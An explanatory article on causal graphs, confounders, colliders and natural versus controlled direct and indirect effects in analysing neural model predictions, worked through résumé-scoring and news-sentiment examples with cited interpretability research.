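# Causal graphs and direct and indirect effects in the analysis of neural model predictions

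## What a causal account of a prediction asks, and the terms it needs

Causal analysis of a neural model's predictions is the study of how the output changes when someone changes one thing about the input or inside the model. Its tools come from statistics and epidemiology, where researchers use them to study whether and how a drug works. For example, suppose an employer uses a language model to score résumés from 0 to 100. When someone changes only the name on one résumé from James to Emily, the score falls by three points. Researchers would then ask whether the name change caused the drop and, if so, by what route it affected the score.

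### Why a gap in the scores does not settle it

Auditors often have no edited résumés to work with. They have a pile of past applications and the scores that went with them. Suppose the pile holds equally many men and women, and the men average 74 points and the women 63. The men also have more experience, six years on average against four. At least two scoring rules would produce exactly these averages:

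- Rule A starts at 50 points, adds 4 for each year of experience and takes off 3 for a woman's name.
- Rule B starts at 41 points, adds 5.5 for each year and ignores the name.

Emily's name lowers her score by three points under rule A and has no effect under rule B, where the whole 11-point gap comes from experience. Nobody can tell from the averages alone which rule is in use. In this toy case, an auditor who also recorded each applicant's experience could tell by comparing men and women with equal years. But real résumés from men and women also differ in job titles, hobbies, colleges and phrasing, and a gap that remains after adjusting for experience may come from any of these.

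The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty on an online forum where posts with a female icon get fewer likes. Readers may be biased against women, or women may write more often about topics that this audience likes less. In another of the survey's examples, the model itself picks up a correlation. A classifier learns to diagnose a condition from the notes of several hospitals. Some hospitals see the condition more often and also format their notes in their own way, so the classifier puts weight on the formatting, and its accuracy drops at new hospitals. A causal account of a prediction covers whatever affects the prediction, so here it includes the formatting, even though formatting does not cause disease.

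### The vocabulary, on one résumé

A *causal graph* is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops. Four variables will do for the résumé:

gender → name → score

gender → work history → score

The *treatment* is the variable that somebody changes (the name), and the *outcome* is the variable whose response they measure (the score). Leaving an arrow out of the graph is a stronger assumption than drawing one because, as Feder and colleagues explain, an arrow means only that one variable may affect another, while a missing arrow means that it does not. The graph above has no arrow from name to work history. That is safe if "name" means the name printed on the page, but doubtful if it means the name employers have known the applicant by for ten years, since that may have affected who hired them.

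A *structural causal model* adds a function for each variable. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, a study of language models by Google DeepMind, define it by four parts: outside variables *U* that nothing in the model determines, inside variables *V*, a function that computes each inside variable from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over *U*. Write *G* for gender, *N* for the name, *W* for the work history and *Y* for the score. Then:

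$$G = U_G, \qquad N = f_N(G, U_N), \qquad W = f_W(G, U_W), \qquad Y = f_Y(N, W)$$

The function $f_Y$ is the scoring model itself, and anyone who has it can run it on any résumé. The functions $f_N$ and $f_W$ describe how parents choose names and how careers go, and nobody has written them down. Much of the difficulty in the causal analysis of text comes from this difference.

An *intervention*, written do(*N* = Emily), replaces the function for the name with a constant. This removes the arrow from gender to name, because gender no longer affects the name. Observing the name is different, because résumés with a woman's name come from women, who in this pile have four years of experience, so under rule A their average score is 63. If the auditor writes Emily on every résumé in the pile, the average experience is five years and the average score is 50 + 20 − 3 = 67. With James on every résumé,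 it is 70. The observed gap is 11 points, and the gap under intervention is 3.

A *potential outcome* is the score that a particular résumé *u* would get under one value of the treatment, $Y_{\text{James}}(u)$ or $Y_{\text{Emily}}(u)$. The effect of the name on that résumé is the difference between these two scores. Holland (1986) stresses in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. "The effect of the name Emily" is therefore incomplete until we specify the alternative, which could be James or a blank line.

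*Counterfactual* questions concern what would have happened in an individual case. To answer them, *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) first infers the values of the outside variables from what actually happened, then intervenes and recomputes. To find what this applicant would have scored had she been a man, the auditor would have to infer her $U_W$ (her talent and luck) from her résumé, set *G* to man, and compute a new name, career and score. Changing only the name on the résumé requires just $f_Y$, but changing the career requires $f_W$ as well.

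A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables that makes them move together even when neither causes the other. Gender confounds name and score because it affects the name on the page and, through work history, the score. Under rule B, it produces the entire gap. A *mediator* lies on a causal path from treatment to outcome. If the treatment is gender instead of the name, name and work history are both mediators, because gender affects the score through them. The labels depend on the question, so a confounder in one study can be the treatment in another.

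Mediators matter because a total effect does not show how much each route contributes. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, retells an example about a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancies, and pregnancy encourages thrombosis, so the two routes have opposite effects and could in principle cancel. Routes also matter in hiring discrimination law. Pearl cites a 1996 ruling in which a US appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee been of a different race and everything else been equal. That question excludes any effect of race that passes through qualifications.

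A *collider* is a variable with two or more causes in the graph, and it causes problems when an analyst selects on it. Suppose men and women in a different applicant pool have equal experience. A recruiter reads every application first and forwards the promising ones, but holds women to a higher standard, so being forwarded depends on both gender and experience. Among the forwarded résumés, the women have more experience than the men, say nine months more on average. Rule A gives them 3 extra points for that experience and takes 3 off for the name, so men and women have equal average scores. An auditor who sees only the forwarded résumés would find no gap, even though the model lowers every woman's score because of her name.

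### One résumé, two names

Nobody can observe both potential outcomes on the same unit, which Holland called the *fundamental problem of causal inference*. A fourth grader who spends the year in a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend it in the old one. Holland described two ways around this problem. The statistical approach estimates an average effect instead of an individual one, ideally by assigning treatments at random so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. The "scientific" approach relies on assumptions about the unit. For example, if a light responds the same way whenever someone flicks the switch (*temporal stability*), and an earlier flick has no lasting effect (*causal transience*), then trying both positions in turn reveals both outcomes.

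Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that the fundamental problem of causal inference does not arise for a trained network, since a researcher can compute the model's output for the same sentence under any intervention. This is right when the weights are fixed and the computation has no randomness. The argument is weaker for a commercial service that samples its answers at random, keeps a memory of earlier conversations or replaces the model with a new version. An auditor of such a service has to rely on averages over many runs.

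Rerunning the model also solves only half of the problem. Feder and colleagues write $X(z)$ for the text as it would have been had some property taken the value *z*, and $f(X(z))$ for the prediction on that text. Anyone with access to the model can compute *f*. $X(z)$ is also easy to get if *z* is the name on the page, but if *z* is the applicant's gender, $X(z)$ is the résumé the applicant would have had if their gender had been different. Nobody can observe that résumé, so the fundamental problem of causal inference remains.

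### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The outcome in a causal study is usually some function of these probabilities. In the résumé example, an auditor could end the prompt with "Should we interview this applicant?" and measure the probability that the next token is "Yes".

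The usual design for a language model is the *transformer*. It turns each token into a list of numbers, the embedding, and passes the lists through a stack of *layers*. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. A layer typically has *attention heads*, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each position separately. A component's *activations* are the numbers it computes for a given input, and a *neuron* is a single entry in such a list of numbers.

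Each part adds its output to a running total at that position, the *residual stream*. In the notation of McGrath and colleagues, with $a^l$ for the attention output of layer *l* and $m^l$ for the MLP output:

$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that the heads within a layer work independently and add their results to the residual stream, which is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a raw score for every possible next token, then rescales these scores into probabilities.

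Because each component adds its output to a running total, it can affect the model's output directly, through what it adds at the final position, and indirectly, through every later component that takes the total as input. In models of this kind, the activations at one position depend only on that token and the ones before it, so changing a name can alter the computation for the text after it but not for the text before it. Only attention carries information between positions, so the name's influence on the final "Yes" has to pass through at least one attention head.

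### Two uses of the method

"By what route" has two readings, and researchers have built a separate line of work on each.

In one, the treatment is a *concept*, a high-level property of the text such as its sentiment or the gender of the person described, and researchers want to know its effect on the prediction. Any mediators are other properties of the text, like the work history. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a classifier that judges the sentiment of news articles. Articles about a controversial politician also tend to contain heated adjectives. An explanation based on correlation might show that the politician's name goes with negative predictions and suggest a political bias, when the adjectives caused those predictions. *CausaLM* also points out that a concept is broader than the words that name it. If the politician's name were deleted, another classifier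 could probably still tell whom the article is about. The same is true of a résumé with the name blacked out.

In the other case, the mediator is a component of the network, such as a neuron or an attention head, and researchers want to know how the effect travels from input to output. Correlation misleads inside the network as well. One common technique is to train a *probing classifier* to predict a property, such as gender, from a layer's activations. Vig and colleagues note that success shows the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. To find out, researchers change the activations and observe the output. The graph is the network's own computation, so it is no longer a matter of judgement. The input supplies the outside variables, and the activations and output are the inside ones. McGrath and colleagues add that treating the network as a causal system does not imply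 that it has learned causal reasoning.

The two uses are hard in nearly opposite ways. People know roughly what a concept means, but it is difficult to change the concept and nothing else. Components are easy to change exactly. McGrath and colleagues observe that a researcher knows this causal model down to the last parameter and can intervene at will, but that its parts are enormously numerous and have no obvious meaning. Finding that a component has an effect also tells the researcher little, because, as *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out, interventions on single neurons link each one to everything downstream and so only reproduce the wiring diagram. It is more informative to measure the size of each effect and choose which components to keep in a smaller graph that a person can read.

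### Where the method comes from

In 1921 the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced path analysis, which measures causes along the arrows of a diagram, and in 1986 the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny set out steps for detecting a mediator with linear equations. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, asked how to separate the direct effect of an exposure from the part relayed through an intermediate variable. They showed that the usual method, adjusting for the intermediate, can give biased answers, and that randomising the exposure is not enough without special assumptions. The standard techniques for drawing and measuring paths covered only linear systems, and Pearl's 2000 textbook treated the indirect effect as a notion without operational meaning. In 2001 Pearl extended the techniques to nonlinear systems, which include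 neural networks, using a definition of the indirect effect in which the mediator takes the value it would have had under the other treatment.

This approach took almost two decades to reach language models. In their history and survey of the field, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) find the first hints of it in 2017 and 2018, when researchers began to alter activations and force single neurons on or off. They credit Vig and colleagues, who applied Pearl's definitions to gender bias in GPT-2, with popularizing the approach in 2020. Feder and colleagues developed CausaLM for concepts at about the same time, and named the GPT-2 study as the only earlier work to use causal inference to explain models in this way. Studies of model components have since multiplied under several names. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) lists activation patching,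 causal tracing and interchange intervention as terms for the same computation of an indirect effect in transformers.

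## Drawing the causal graph for a text model

Estimating a concept's effect on a prediction starts with a causal graph. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) first require someone to state which concepts matter and which of them affect others. They do not require the functions that the arrows represent, because nobody knows those functions for real text.

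For a text model, the graph is easiest to draw in layers:

world → concepts → text → representation → prediction

In the résumé example, the world contains the applicant's parents, schools and employers. They determine concepts such as the applicant's name and years of experience. These concepts, together with the applicant's way of writing, produce the words on the page. The model turns the words into lists of numbers (the representation) and computes a score from those numbers.

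In *CausaLM*, Feder and colleagues write the production of concepts and text as two equations. The trained model adds two more:

$$(C_0, \dots, C_k) = h(\varepsilon_C), \qquad X = g(C_0, \dots, C_k, \varepsilon_X), \qquad R = \phi(X), \qquad \hat{Y} = f(R)$$

Each $C_j$ is 1 if the text contains concept $j$ and 0 if it does not. The noise term $\varepsilon_C$ represents everything in the world that determines the concepts, and $\varepsilon_X$ represents everything else that shapes the wording, such as the author's style. The model consists of the encoder $\phi$ and the classifier $f$; $h$ and $g$ are not part of it.

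The equations come with an important assumption, which is that someone could change one concept and leave all the others untouched.

### One news article, three graphs

The three graphs in *CausaLM* are for the news-sentiment classifier mentioned earlier and include two concepts, the adjectives in the article and the political figure it discusses. The sample article, about a State of the Union address, contains both "masterful" and "petty".

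In the graph of the original process, both concepts, the political figure and the adjectives, have arrows to the text, which leads to the representation and then the prediction. The dashed line between the two concepts means that one may affect the other or that they may share a cause. The political figure confounds the effect of the adjectives because it influences which adjectives the writer picks and also changes the text in other ways, such as by affecting which topics come up.

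Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose half of the articles are about a controversial politician and half about an uncontroversial one. Heated adjectives appear in 80% of the articles about the controversial politician and in 20% of the others. The classifier gives each article a 30% probability of being "negative", plus 20 percentage points if it is about the controversial politician and 10 if it contains heated adjectives. The average probability is then 56% for articles with heated adjectives and 34% for articles without them. The gap is 22 points, although the adjectives add only 10.

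Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, use a similar graph for restaurant reviews. The treatment is the review's sentiment *a*, the outcome is the text *x*, and a hidden confounder *z* (the restaurant's popularity, the customer's tastes) affects both. Intervening on the sentiment removes the arrow from *z* to *a*, which changes the weights in the average:

$$p(x \mid a) = \sum_z p(x \mid a, z)\,p(z \mid a), \qquad p(x \mid do(a)) = \sum_z p(x \mid a, z)\,p(z)$$

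In the news example, *z* is the politician and the prediction takes the place of *x*. The controversial politician has a weight of 80% among articles with heated adjectives, but 50% under the intervention, as in the whole collection. The average is then 50% with heated adjectives (half of 60% plus half of 40%) and 40% without them (half of 50% plus half of 30%), so the gap is the correct 10 points. This calculation, called *backdoor adjustment*, needs data on the confounder. Hu and Li have only indirect signs of it, such as the type of food, and only for a small share of the reviews.

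The second graph in *CausaLM* describes editing the text. It replaces *g* with a process that uses the other concepts as before but generates text as if adjectives did not exist. Deleting adjectives is simple, but swapping the politician is much harder because the topics would have to change too. In 2021, Feder and colleagues considered such rewriting infeasible in most cases, but two years later Gat and colleagues were prompting language models to do it.

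The third graph leaves the text alone and describes editing the representation. It has arrows running straight from the concepts to the representation, which is an approximation, since the encoder only ever receives the text. Further training makes the encoder "forget" a concept *C*, giving a new encoder $\phi^C$ that should satisfy

$$f(\phi^C(X)) = f(\phi^C(X'))$$

for any two texts *X* and *X′* that differ at most in *C*. An encoder that turned every text into zeros would pass this test, so $\phi^C$ must also represent the remaining concepts as the original encoder does.

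For all three graphs, Feder and colleagues measure an effect by adding up the absolute changes in the average class probabilities. If the probabilities of three classes go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The sum has no sign, so an auditor would have to check the probabilities to see which class gained.

The assumption that one concept can change alone fails when that concept causes another. Feder and colleagues give the example of a classifier that reads a doctor's note and predicts whether the patient will stay in hospital. Depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts all affect the doctor's recommendation, which shapes the note. Removing depression therefore changes the recommendation, and the estimate mixes depression's own effect with its effect through the recommendation. If depression is the recommendation's only cause and the note reflects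 only the recommendation, it makes no sense to ask for a note in which the depression has changed and the recommendation has not.

### "Direct" depends on the variables in the graph

A text classifier takes only text as input. If that input includes a form field for the applicant's gender, the field belongs in the text node. Gender can affect the score only by changing the text, so a complete graph has no arrow from gender to score. A "direct effect" of gender can still make sense, but only relative to a particular graph. Pearl uses the term for an influence that no other variable in the graph mediates, so if the analyst leaves a variable out, any effect that passes through it counts as direct.

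Setting aside the dispute over whether gender can be a node at all, here is a graph for résumés:

gender → name → text

gender → hobbies → text

gender → career gap → text

gender → career gap → experience → text

text → score

Suppose the model takes off 3 points for a woman's name, 2 for netball among the hobbies and 4 for a visible career gap, and adds 4 for each year of experience. Half of the women and none of the men list netball. Half of the women and a quarter of the men have a career gap, and each gap costs two years of experience. On average, women lose 3 points through their names, 1 through hobbies, 1 through visible gaps and 2 through lost experience, or 7 in total. How much of this is direct depends on the mediators that the analyst draws:

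| Mediators in the graph | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7 | 0 |
| Experience | −5 | −2 |
| Experience, career gap | −4 | −3 |
| Experience, career gap, hobbies | −3 | −4 |
| Experience, career gap, hobbies, name | 0 | −7 |
| The text as a single node | 0 | −7 |

The model gives every applicant the same score in each row.

Merging nodes has similar consequences. An analyst who combines hobbies, career gaps and experience into one node called "qualifications" will find that 4 of the 7 points pass through that node, but one of those points is the penalty for netball, which has nothing to do with the job. A small direct effect is therefore weak evidence that a model is fair unless we know what went into the mediators.

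Pearl imagines a law that forbids employers from asking about gender. If employers had no other indication of it, any remaining preference for one sex would be an indirect effect of gender. Real résumés rarely meet that condition, because details such as playing netball can still suggest the applicant's gender after the name is removed.

The prediction and the thing it predicts can also have different graphs. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a collection of synthetic datasets for testing explanations, includes a résumé graph with nine concepts, one of which is the applicant's true quality. Gender has an arrow to education but none to quality, so it affects quality only through education and its effects. But every concept, including gender, has an arrow to the text. A model trained on these texts could learn to use signs of gender in the wording, and its predictions would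 then depend on gender in a way that true quality does not.

### Deep and surface structure

Han, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surface Structure*, ask whether language models understand a problem's meaning or just react to its wording. They split each question into a deep structure and a surface structure. In "What is 50 times 20?", the deep structure is the numbers and the operation, and the surface structure is the phrasing. Their graph has one path from question to answer through each structure. They call the path through the deep structure direct and the path through the surface structure indirect. But both paths pass through an intermediate variable, and they acknowledge in an appendix that the two structures are parallel mediators.

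In *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) use the labels almost the other way round. In their graph, the numbers in a maths problem should affect the model's answer through the correct result, and any influence that bypasses the correct result is direct. They measure this direct effect by changing the numbers while keeping the result the same, for example by replacing 12 + 13 with 10 + 15. The path from wording to answer is also direct. A large direct effect is therefore undesirable in this graph, although it is desirable in Han and colleagues' graph.

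Han and colleagues state that changing the deep structure inevitably changes the wording too, but their graph has no arrow from deep structure to wording. Adding one would make their labels less arbitrary, because deep structure could then be the treatment and wording its mediator, and "direct" would have its usual meaning.

The same link makes it impossible to measure either effect exactly. Measuring the indirect effect requires a question that keeps its original meaning but is worded as it would be if that meaning had changed, which nobody can write. Han and colleagues therefore compare two edits. For arithmetic, one edit blanks out a core word ("What is ___ times 20?") and the other blanks out a nearby word that matters less ("What ___ 50 times 20?"). Their approximate direct effect is the share of answers that change after the core edit minus the share that change after the other edit.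 If these shares were 90% and 30%, the result would be 0.6. This difference is actually the total effect of making one edit instead of the other, so it isolates the effect of meaning only if both edits disturb the wording equally.

Han and colleagues tested 12 models of the time on five tasks, and the approximate direct effect was positive in most cases. GPT and Claude models depended more on deep structure, while open models such as Llama were more sensitive to wording, though less so as they got larger. This is modest evidence of comprehension, because a model that had memorised "50 times 20 is 1000" would also change its answer when the 50 disappeared. Han and colleagues also started from the questions each model had originally answered correctly, so the questions differ between models and the weaker models' sets are probably easier.

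### The graph of the network and the graph of the world

The layered graph shows the network's own computation only after the text. Everything before the text is a hypothesis about the world, and full access to the network does not confirm the arrows in that part of the graph.

Knowing the computation helps with hidden confounders. Inside the network, any common cause of a component and the output must be the input or another activation, and researchers can record both. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) relies on this kind of guarantee. It describes a network in which the input affects the prediction only through a layer of concept scores:

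$$X \to Z \to M \to \hat{Y}$$

Here *Z* is the representation and *M* the concept scores. The design rules out unmeasured confounding between *M* and the prediction, conditional on the input. This guarantee applies to the computed scores, but it does not ensure that a score labelled "experience" corresponds to what people mean by experience.

Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* that analysts usually assume in advance a graph of the form concepts → text → prediction. Their own graph has the form text → concepts → prediction, and they infer its arrows from data. A concept here is part of the model's interpretation of the text, such as whether it classifies a patient's message as mentioning sensitivity to light. The model proposes the concepts, labels each text with them and writes altered versions of the texts.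 An algorithm then searches for arrows that fit the results.

This changes the question from how the patient's condition shaped the message to how the model organises what it reads. The graph still assumes that all of the text's influence passes through the listed concepts. The labels also come from separate prompts, so the model may not use those concepts when it makes its prediction. No true graph is available for comparison, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues check whether their graphs are stable and whether each node's causes predict it well.

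Researchers can also make the upstream part known by inventing it. In the datasets of Toker and colleagues, a formula sets each concept and GPT-4o writes the text. Work experience has levels from 0 to 2, and its formula is

$$W = \text{round}(0.5A + 0.3E + \varepsilon_W)$$

with any result outside that range moved to the nearest end. *A* is the age group and *E* the level of education. With no noise, an applicant in the oldest group (*A* = 2) with a bachelor's degree (*E* = 1) gets 1.3, which rounds to 1, meaning 6 to 10 years of experience. If an intervention gives the same applicant a doctorate (*E* = 3), the result is 1.9, which rounds to 2, or 11 to 25 years.

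This probably doesn't match reality, since people who spend years on a doctorate usually have less work experience at a given age. Toker and colleagues argue that their graphs need not be realistic because the researchers are testing explanations of how a model behaves, and its behaviour on unrealistic data can still be explained correctly or incorrectly. That is a good defence of a benchmark, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know how a model would treat real applicants if their circumstances had been different.

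### Mistakes that change the answer

Some mistakes in an assumed graph make the estimate wrong, but others do little harm. Leaving hobbies out of the résumé graph moves one point from the indirect to the direct effect but does not change the total. Drawing an arrow that does not exist in the world usually only makes the estimate somewhat less precise.

The most familiar error is leaving out a confounder. An analyst who omits the politician from the news graph will report that heated adjectives add 22 points instead of 10, and collecting more articles will not correct the estimate. Gat and colleagues prove a more general result about explanation methods that use only the observed data. To any process that generates text, they add a hidden confounder that leaves the observed texts unchanged but reverses which of two concepts has the larger effect on some model. The explanation method ranks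 the concepts the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

Conditioning on a collider can hide an effect completely, as it did with the résumés that the recruiter forwarded. An analyst of news articles runs the same risk if the sample includes only articles that drew complaints and readers complain about both the controversial politician and heated adjectives. To catch this, the analyst has to include complaints in the graph.

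Treating a mediator as a confounder is also a mistake. Suppose the politician in the news example is the treatment. Predictions average 58% for articles about the controversial politician and 32% for the others, a gap of 26 points that shrinks to 20 among articles with the same kind of adjectives. The same articles and predictions are consistent with two causal graphs. If the politician provokes the heated adjectives, they are a mediator and the total effect is 26 points, so holding them fixed underestimates it by 6. But if each newspaper's political leaning determines both whom it covers and how heated its language is, the adjectives are part of a confounding path and the correct estimate is 20.

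Gat and colleagues advise holding confounders fixed and letting mediators change, unless the aim is to measure a direct effect. The text itself mediates every concept's effect on the prediction, so if an analyst holds the whole text fixed, no concept has any effect. Comparing only articles with nearly identical wording can hide part of a concept's effect for the same reason.

When the direction of an arrow is in doubt, an analyst can report both 20 and 26 and say which graph each number belongs to. Feder and colleagues point out that methods that state no causal graph still make assumptions about the world. In this example, even an analyst who draws no graph has to choose, because every comparison of the two politicians either holds the adjectives fixed or lets them vary.

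## Choosing which effect to measure

A causal graph shows which routes an effect can take, but an analyst has to decide which variables along those routes to hold fixed and at what values. Different choices can give very different effect sizes for the same model.

Suppose an employer screens résumés in two steps. In the first step, a language model writes a short note about the applicant. In the second, the model receives the résumé and the note and gives a probability that it would recommend an interview. For one particular résumé, the note describes the applicant as a leader if the name on the page is James but not if it is Emily. The treatment *A* is the name (0 for Emily, 1 for James), the mediator *M* is the note (1 if it mentions leadership) and the outcome *Y* is the probability. An auditor who can put either note beside either name gets four results:

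| | Note without leadership (*M* = 0) | Note with leadership (*M* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Emily (*A* = 0) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| James (*A* = 1) | 0.40 | 0.75 |

In normal use the system produces only 0.30 and 0.75. The auditor has to create the other two combinations by hand.

### Five effects from four numbers

$M(a')$ is the note the model writes when the name is $a'$, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the probability when the name $a$ appears beside that note. $Y(a, M(a'))$ is a *nested counterfactual* because one hypothetical value is an input to another. For example, $Y(1, M(0))$, the probability for James with Emily's note, is 0.40.

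| Effect | Definition | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | $Y(1,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))$ | 0.45 | What happens if the name changes and the note changes with it? |
| Controlled direct effect, CDE(*m*) | $Y(1,m) - Y(0,m)$ | 0.10 for *m* = 0, 0.25 for *m* = 1 | How much does the name matter if the note is always *m*? |
| Natural direct effect (NDE) | $Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(0))$ | 0.10 | How much does the name matter if the note stays as it was for Emily? |
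| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | $Y(0,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))$ | 0.20 | How much would Emily gain from James's note? |
| Total indirect effect (TIE) | $Y(1,M(1)) - Y(1,M(0))$ | 0.35 | How much would James lose with Emily's note? |

For a collection of résumés, each effect is the average of these differences.

The NDE equals CDE(0) here only because Emily's note does not mention leadership. Suppose many résumés all have the same four probabilities, and the note mentions leadership on 20% of them under Emily's name and 70% under James's. The CDE is still 0.10 without a mention of leadership and 0.25 with one, but the NDE is now 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.13. Pearl shows that in simple models the NDE is always an average of the CDEs, weighted by the mediator's distribution at baseline.

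### Controlled effects for policies, natural effects for explanations

The controlled direct effect (CDE) suits a decision that would fix the mediator. If the employer replaces every note with one standard sentence, changing the name will still move the probability by 0.10 or 0.25, depending on whether the sentence mentions leadership, so whoever writes the sentence needs to know both numbers.

The natural effects suit an explanation of what the system already does. An auditor who wants to know why James gets 45 points more than Emily has no reason to give everyone the same note, since the system doesn't do that. Pearl calls the controlled effect prescriptive and the natural effects descriptive, and illustrates the difference with a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin. One patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The NDE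 for this patient is zero, because without the drug the patient takes no aspirin, but the CDE at a fixed dose of aspirin is not zero. Both numbers are useful. If the manufacturer got rid of the headaches, the drug would stop working for this patient, but it would still work if a doctor prescribed aspirin alongside it.

As the headache example shows, natural effects can also predict the results of a policy if the policy cuts a route instead of fixing a variable. The employer could do this by showing different names to the two steps:

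- If the first step always sees Emily and the second sees the real name, the remaining gap between James and Emily is the NDE, 0.10.
- If the first step sees the real name and the second always sees Emily, the gap is the NIE, 0.20.
- If the first step sees the real name and the second always sees James, the gap is the TIE, 0.35.

The last two policies both hide the real name from the second step, but the remaining gap depends on which replacement name the employer uses.

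In a hiring example with men as the baseline, Pearl interprets the natural direct effect (NDE) as the change in men's hiring if employers treated their applications as though they came from women. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the change if men instead had the same qualifications as women. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because fixing the mediator at any value does not block the direct path.

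Subtracting the CDE from the total effect does not always give an indirect effect. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* points out that the CDE need not be part of the total effect. In the example, the difference is 0.35 or 0.20, depending on the note. If James's note did not mention leadership either, the total effect would be only 0.10, while CDE(1) would still be 0.25. The difference would then be −0.15, even though the name would have no effect on the note.

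The two kinds of effect also need different information. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, writes the CDE using only interventions:

$$\text{CDE}(m) = E[Y \mid do(A=1, M=m)] - E[Y \mid do(A=0, M=m)]$$

An experiment that sets both the name and the note can measure this. The natural effects also require knowing which note each résumé would have had under the other name. We can easily find that out for a model by running it twice, but with data about people we need extra identification assumptions.

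### Why the direct and indirect effects may not add up

The NDE and NIE in the example add up to 0.30, which is 0.15 short of the total effect. To see where the rest went, add and subtract $Y(1, M(0))$ in the definition of the total effect:

$$\text{TE} = \underbrace{Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(0))}_{\text{NDE}} + \underbrace{Y(1,M(1)) - Y(1,M(0))}_{\text{TIE}}$$

This always holds, because the added term cancels. Here it gives 0.10 + 0.35 = 0.45. The TIE and the NIE both change the note from Emily's to James's, but the TIE does so under James's name and the NIE under Emily's. The difference between them is the interaction:

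$$\text{INT} = \text{TIE} - \text{NIE} = Y(1,M(1)) - Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(1)) + Y(0,M(0))$$

With the numbers above, this is 0.75 − 0.40 − 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.15. Substituting NIE + INT for the TIE gives the general identity:

$$\text{TE} = \text{NDE} + \text{NIE} + \text{INT}$$

Here the interaction means that the model gives more weight to a note about leadership when the applicant is called James. The note adds 35 points for James and 20 for Emily. In the pile of résumés, where the name changes half of the notes, the interaction is half as large (0.075), and the identity gives 0.13 + 0.10 + 0.075 = 0.305.

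Pearl arrives at the same result by reversing the treatment. The total effect equals the NDE of going from Emily to James minus the NIE of going from James to Emily, or 0.10 − (−0.35) = 0.45. The direct and indirect effects depend on the choice of baseline. With James as the baseline, the direct effect is −0.25 and the indirect effect is −0.35, which add up to −0.60, while the total effect is −0.45. The sum is smaller in magnitude than the total effect when going from Emily to James and larger when going from James to Emily, but the interaction is +0.15 both times.

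A small equation shows when the parts do add up. Let

$$Y = c + \alpha A + \beta M + \gamma A M$$

For a treatment that goes from 0 to 1, the effects are

$$\text{NDE} = \alpha + \gamma M(0), \qquad \text{NIE} = \beta\,[M(1) - M(0)], \qquad \text{INT} = \gamma\,[M(1) - M(0)]$$

The screening example has *c* = 0.30, α = 0.10, β = 0.20 and γ = 0.15. An ordinary linear model has no product term, so γ is zero and the NDE and NIE add up to the total effect. They would still add up in a nonlinear model where *M* entered the equation as a square, as long as the name and the note contributed separately.

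In a neural network, the NDE and NIE need not add up to the total effect, because the network repeatedly sums signals and applies a nonlinear function to the result. One common function outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the input is *A* + *M* − 1, the output is 1 when *A* and *M* are both 1, and 0 when either is 0. If changing *A* from 0 to 1 also changes *M* from 0 to 1, the total effect is 1, but the NDE and NIE are both zero. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells a medical version, in which a drug activates a protein and the two fight the disease only in combination, so the drug works but has no direct or indirect effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves that the interaction in a network is zero if everything after the component is linear, apart from a constant, over the range in question.

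An analyst who wants to split the total effect into only two parts has to include the interaction in one of them. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, suggest letting the research question decide. If the question is whether there is a mediated effect in addition to the direct one, they recommend NDE + TIE (0.10 + 0.35 in the example). By the same logic, someone who takes the mediated effect for granted and asks whether any effect bypasses the note would use the NIE and a direct effect measured with James's note in place (0.20 + 0.25). Nguyen and colleagues do not regard the existence of two answers as a weakness, because they think the original question wrongly assumes that the total effect splits into two parts that do not interact.

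The choice matters most when someone reports the share of an effect that a mediator carries. The note carries 44% of the total effect if the analyst divides the NIE by the TE, and 78% if the analyst divides the TIE by the TE. Dividing the NIE by the sum of the NDE and NIE gives 67%, but that sum is not the total effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* raises this objection to an earlier method for several mediators. It is usually better to report the NDE, NIE and interaction separately.

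### Two effects with the same name

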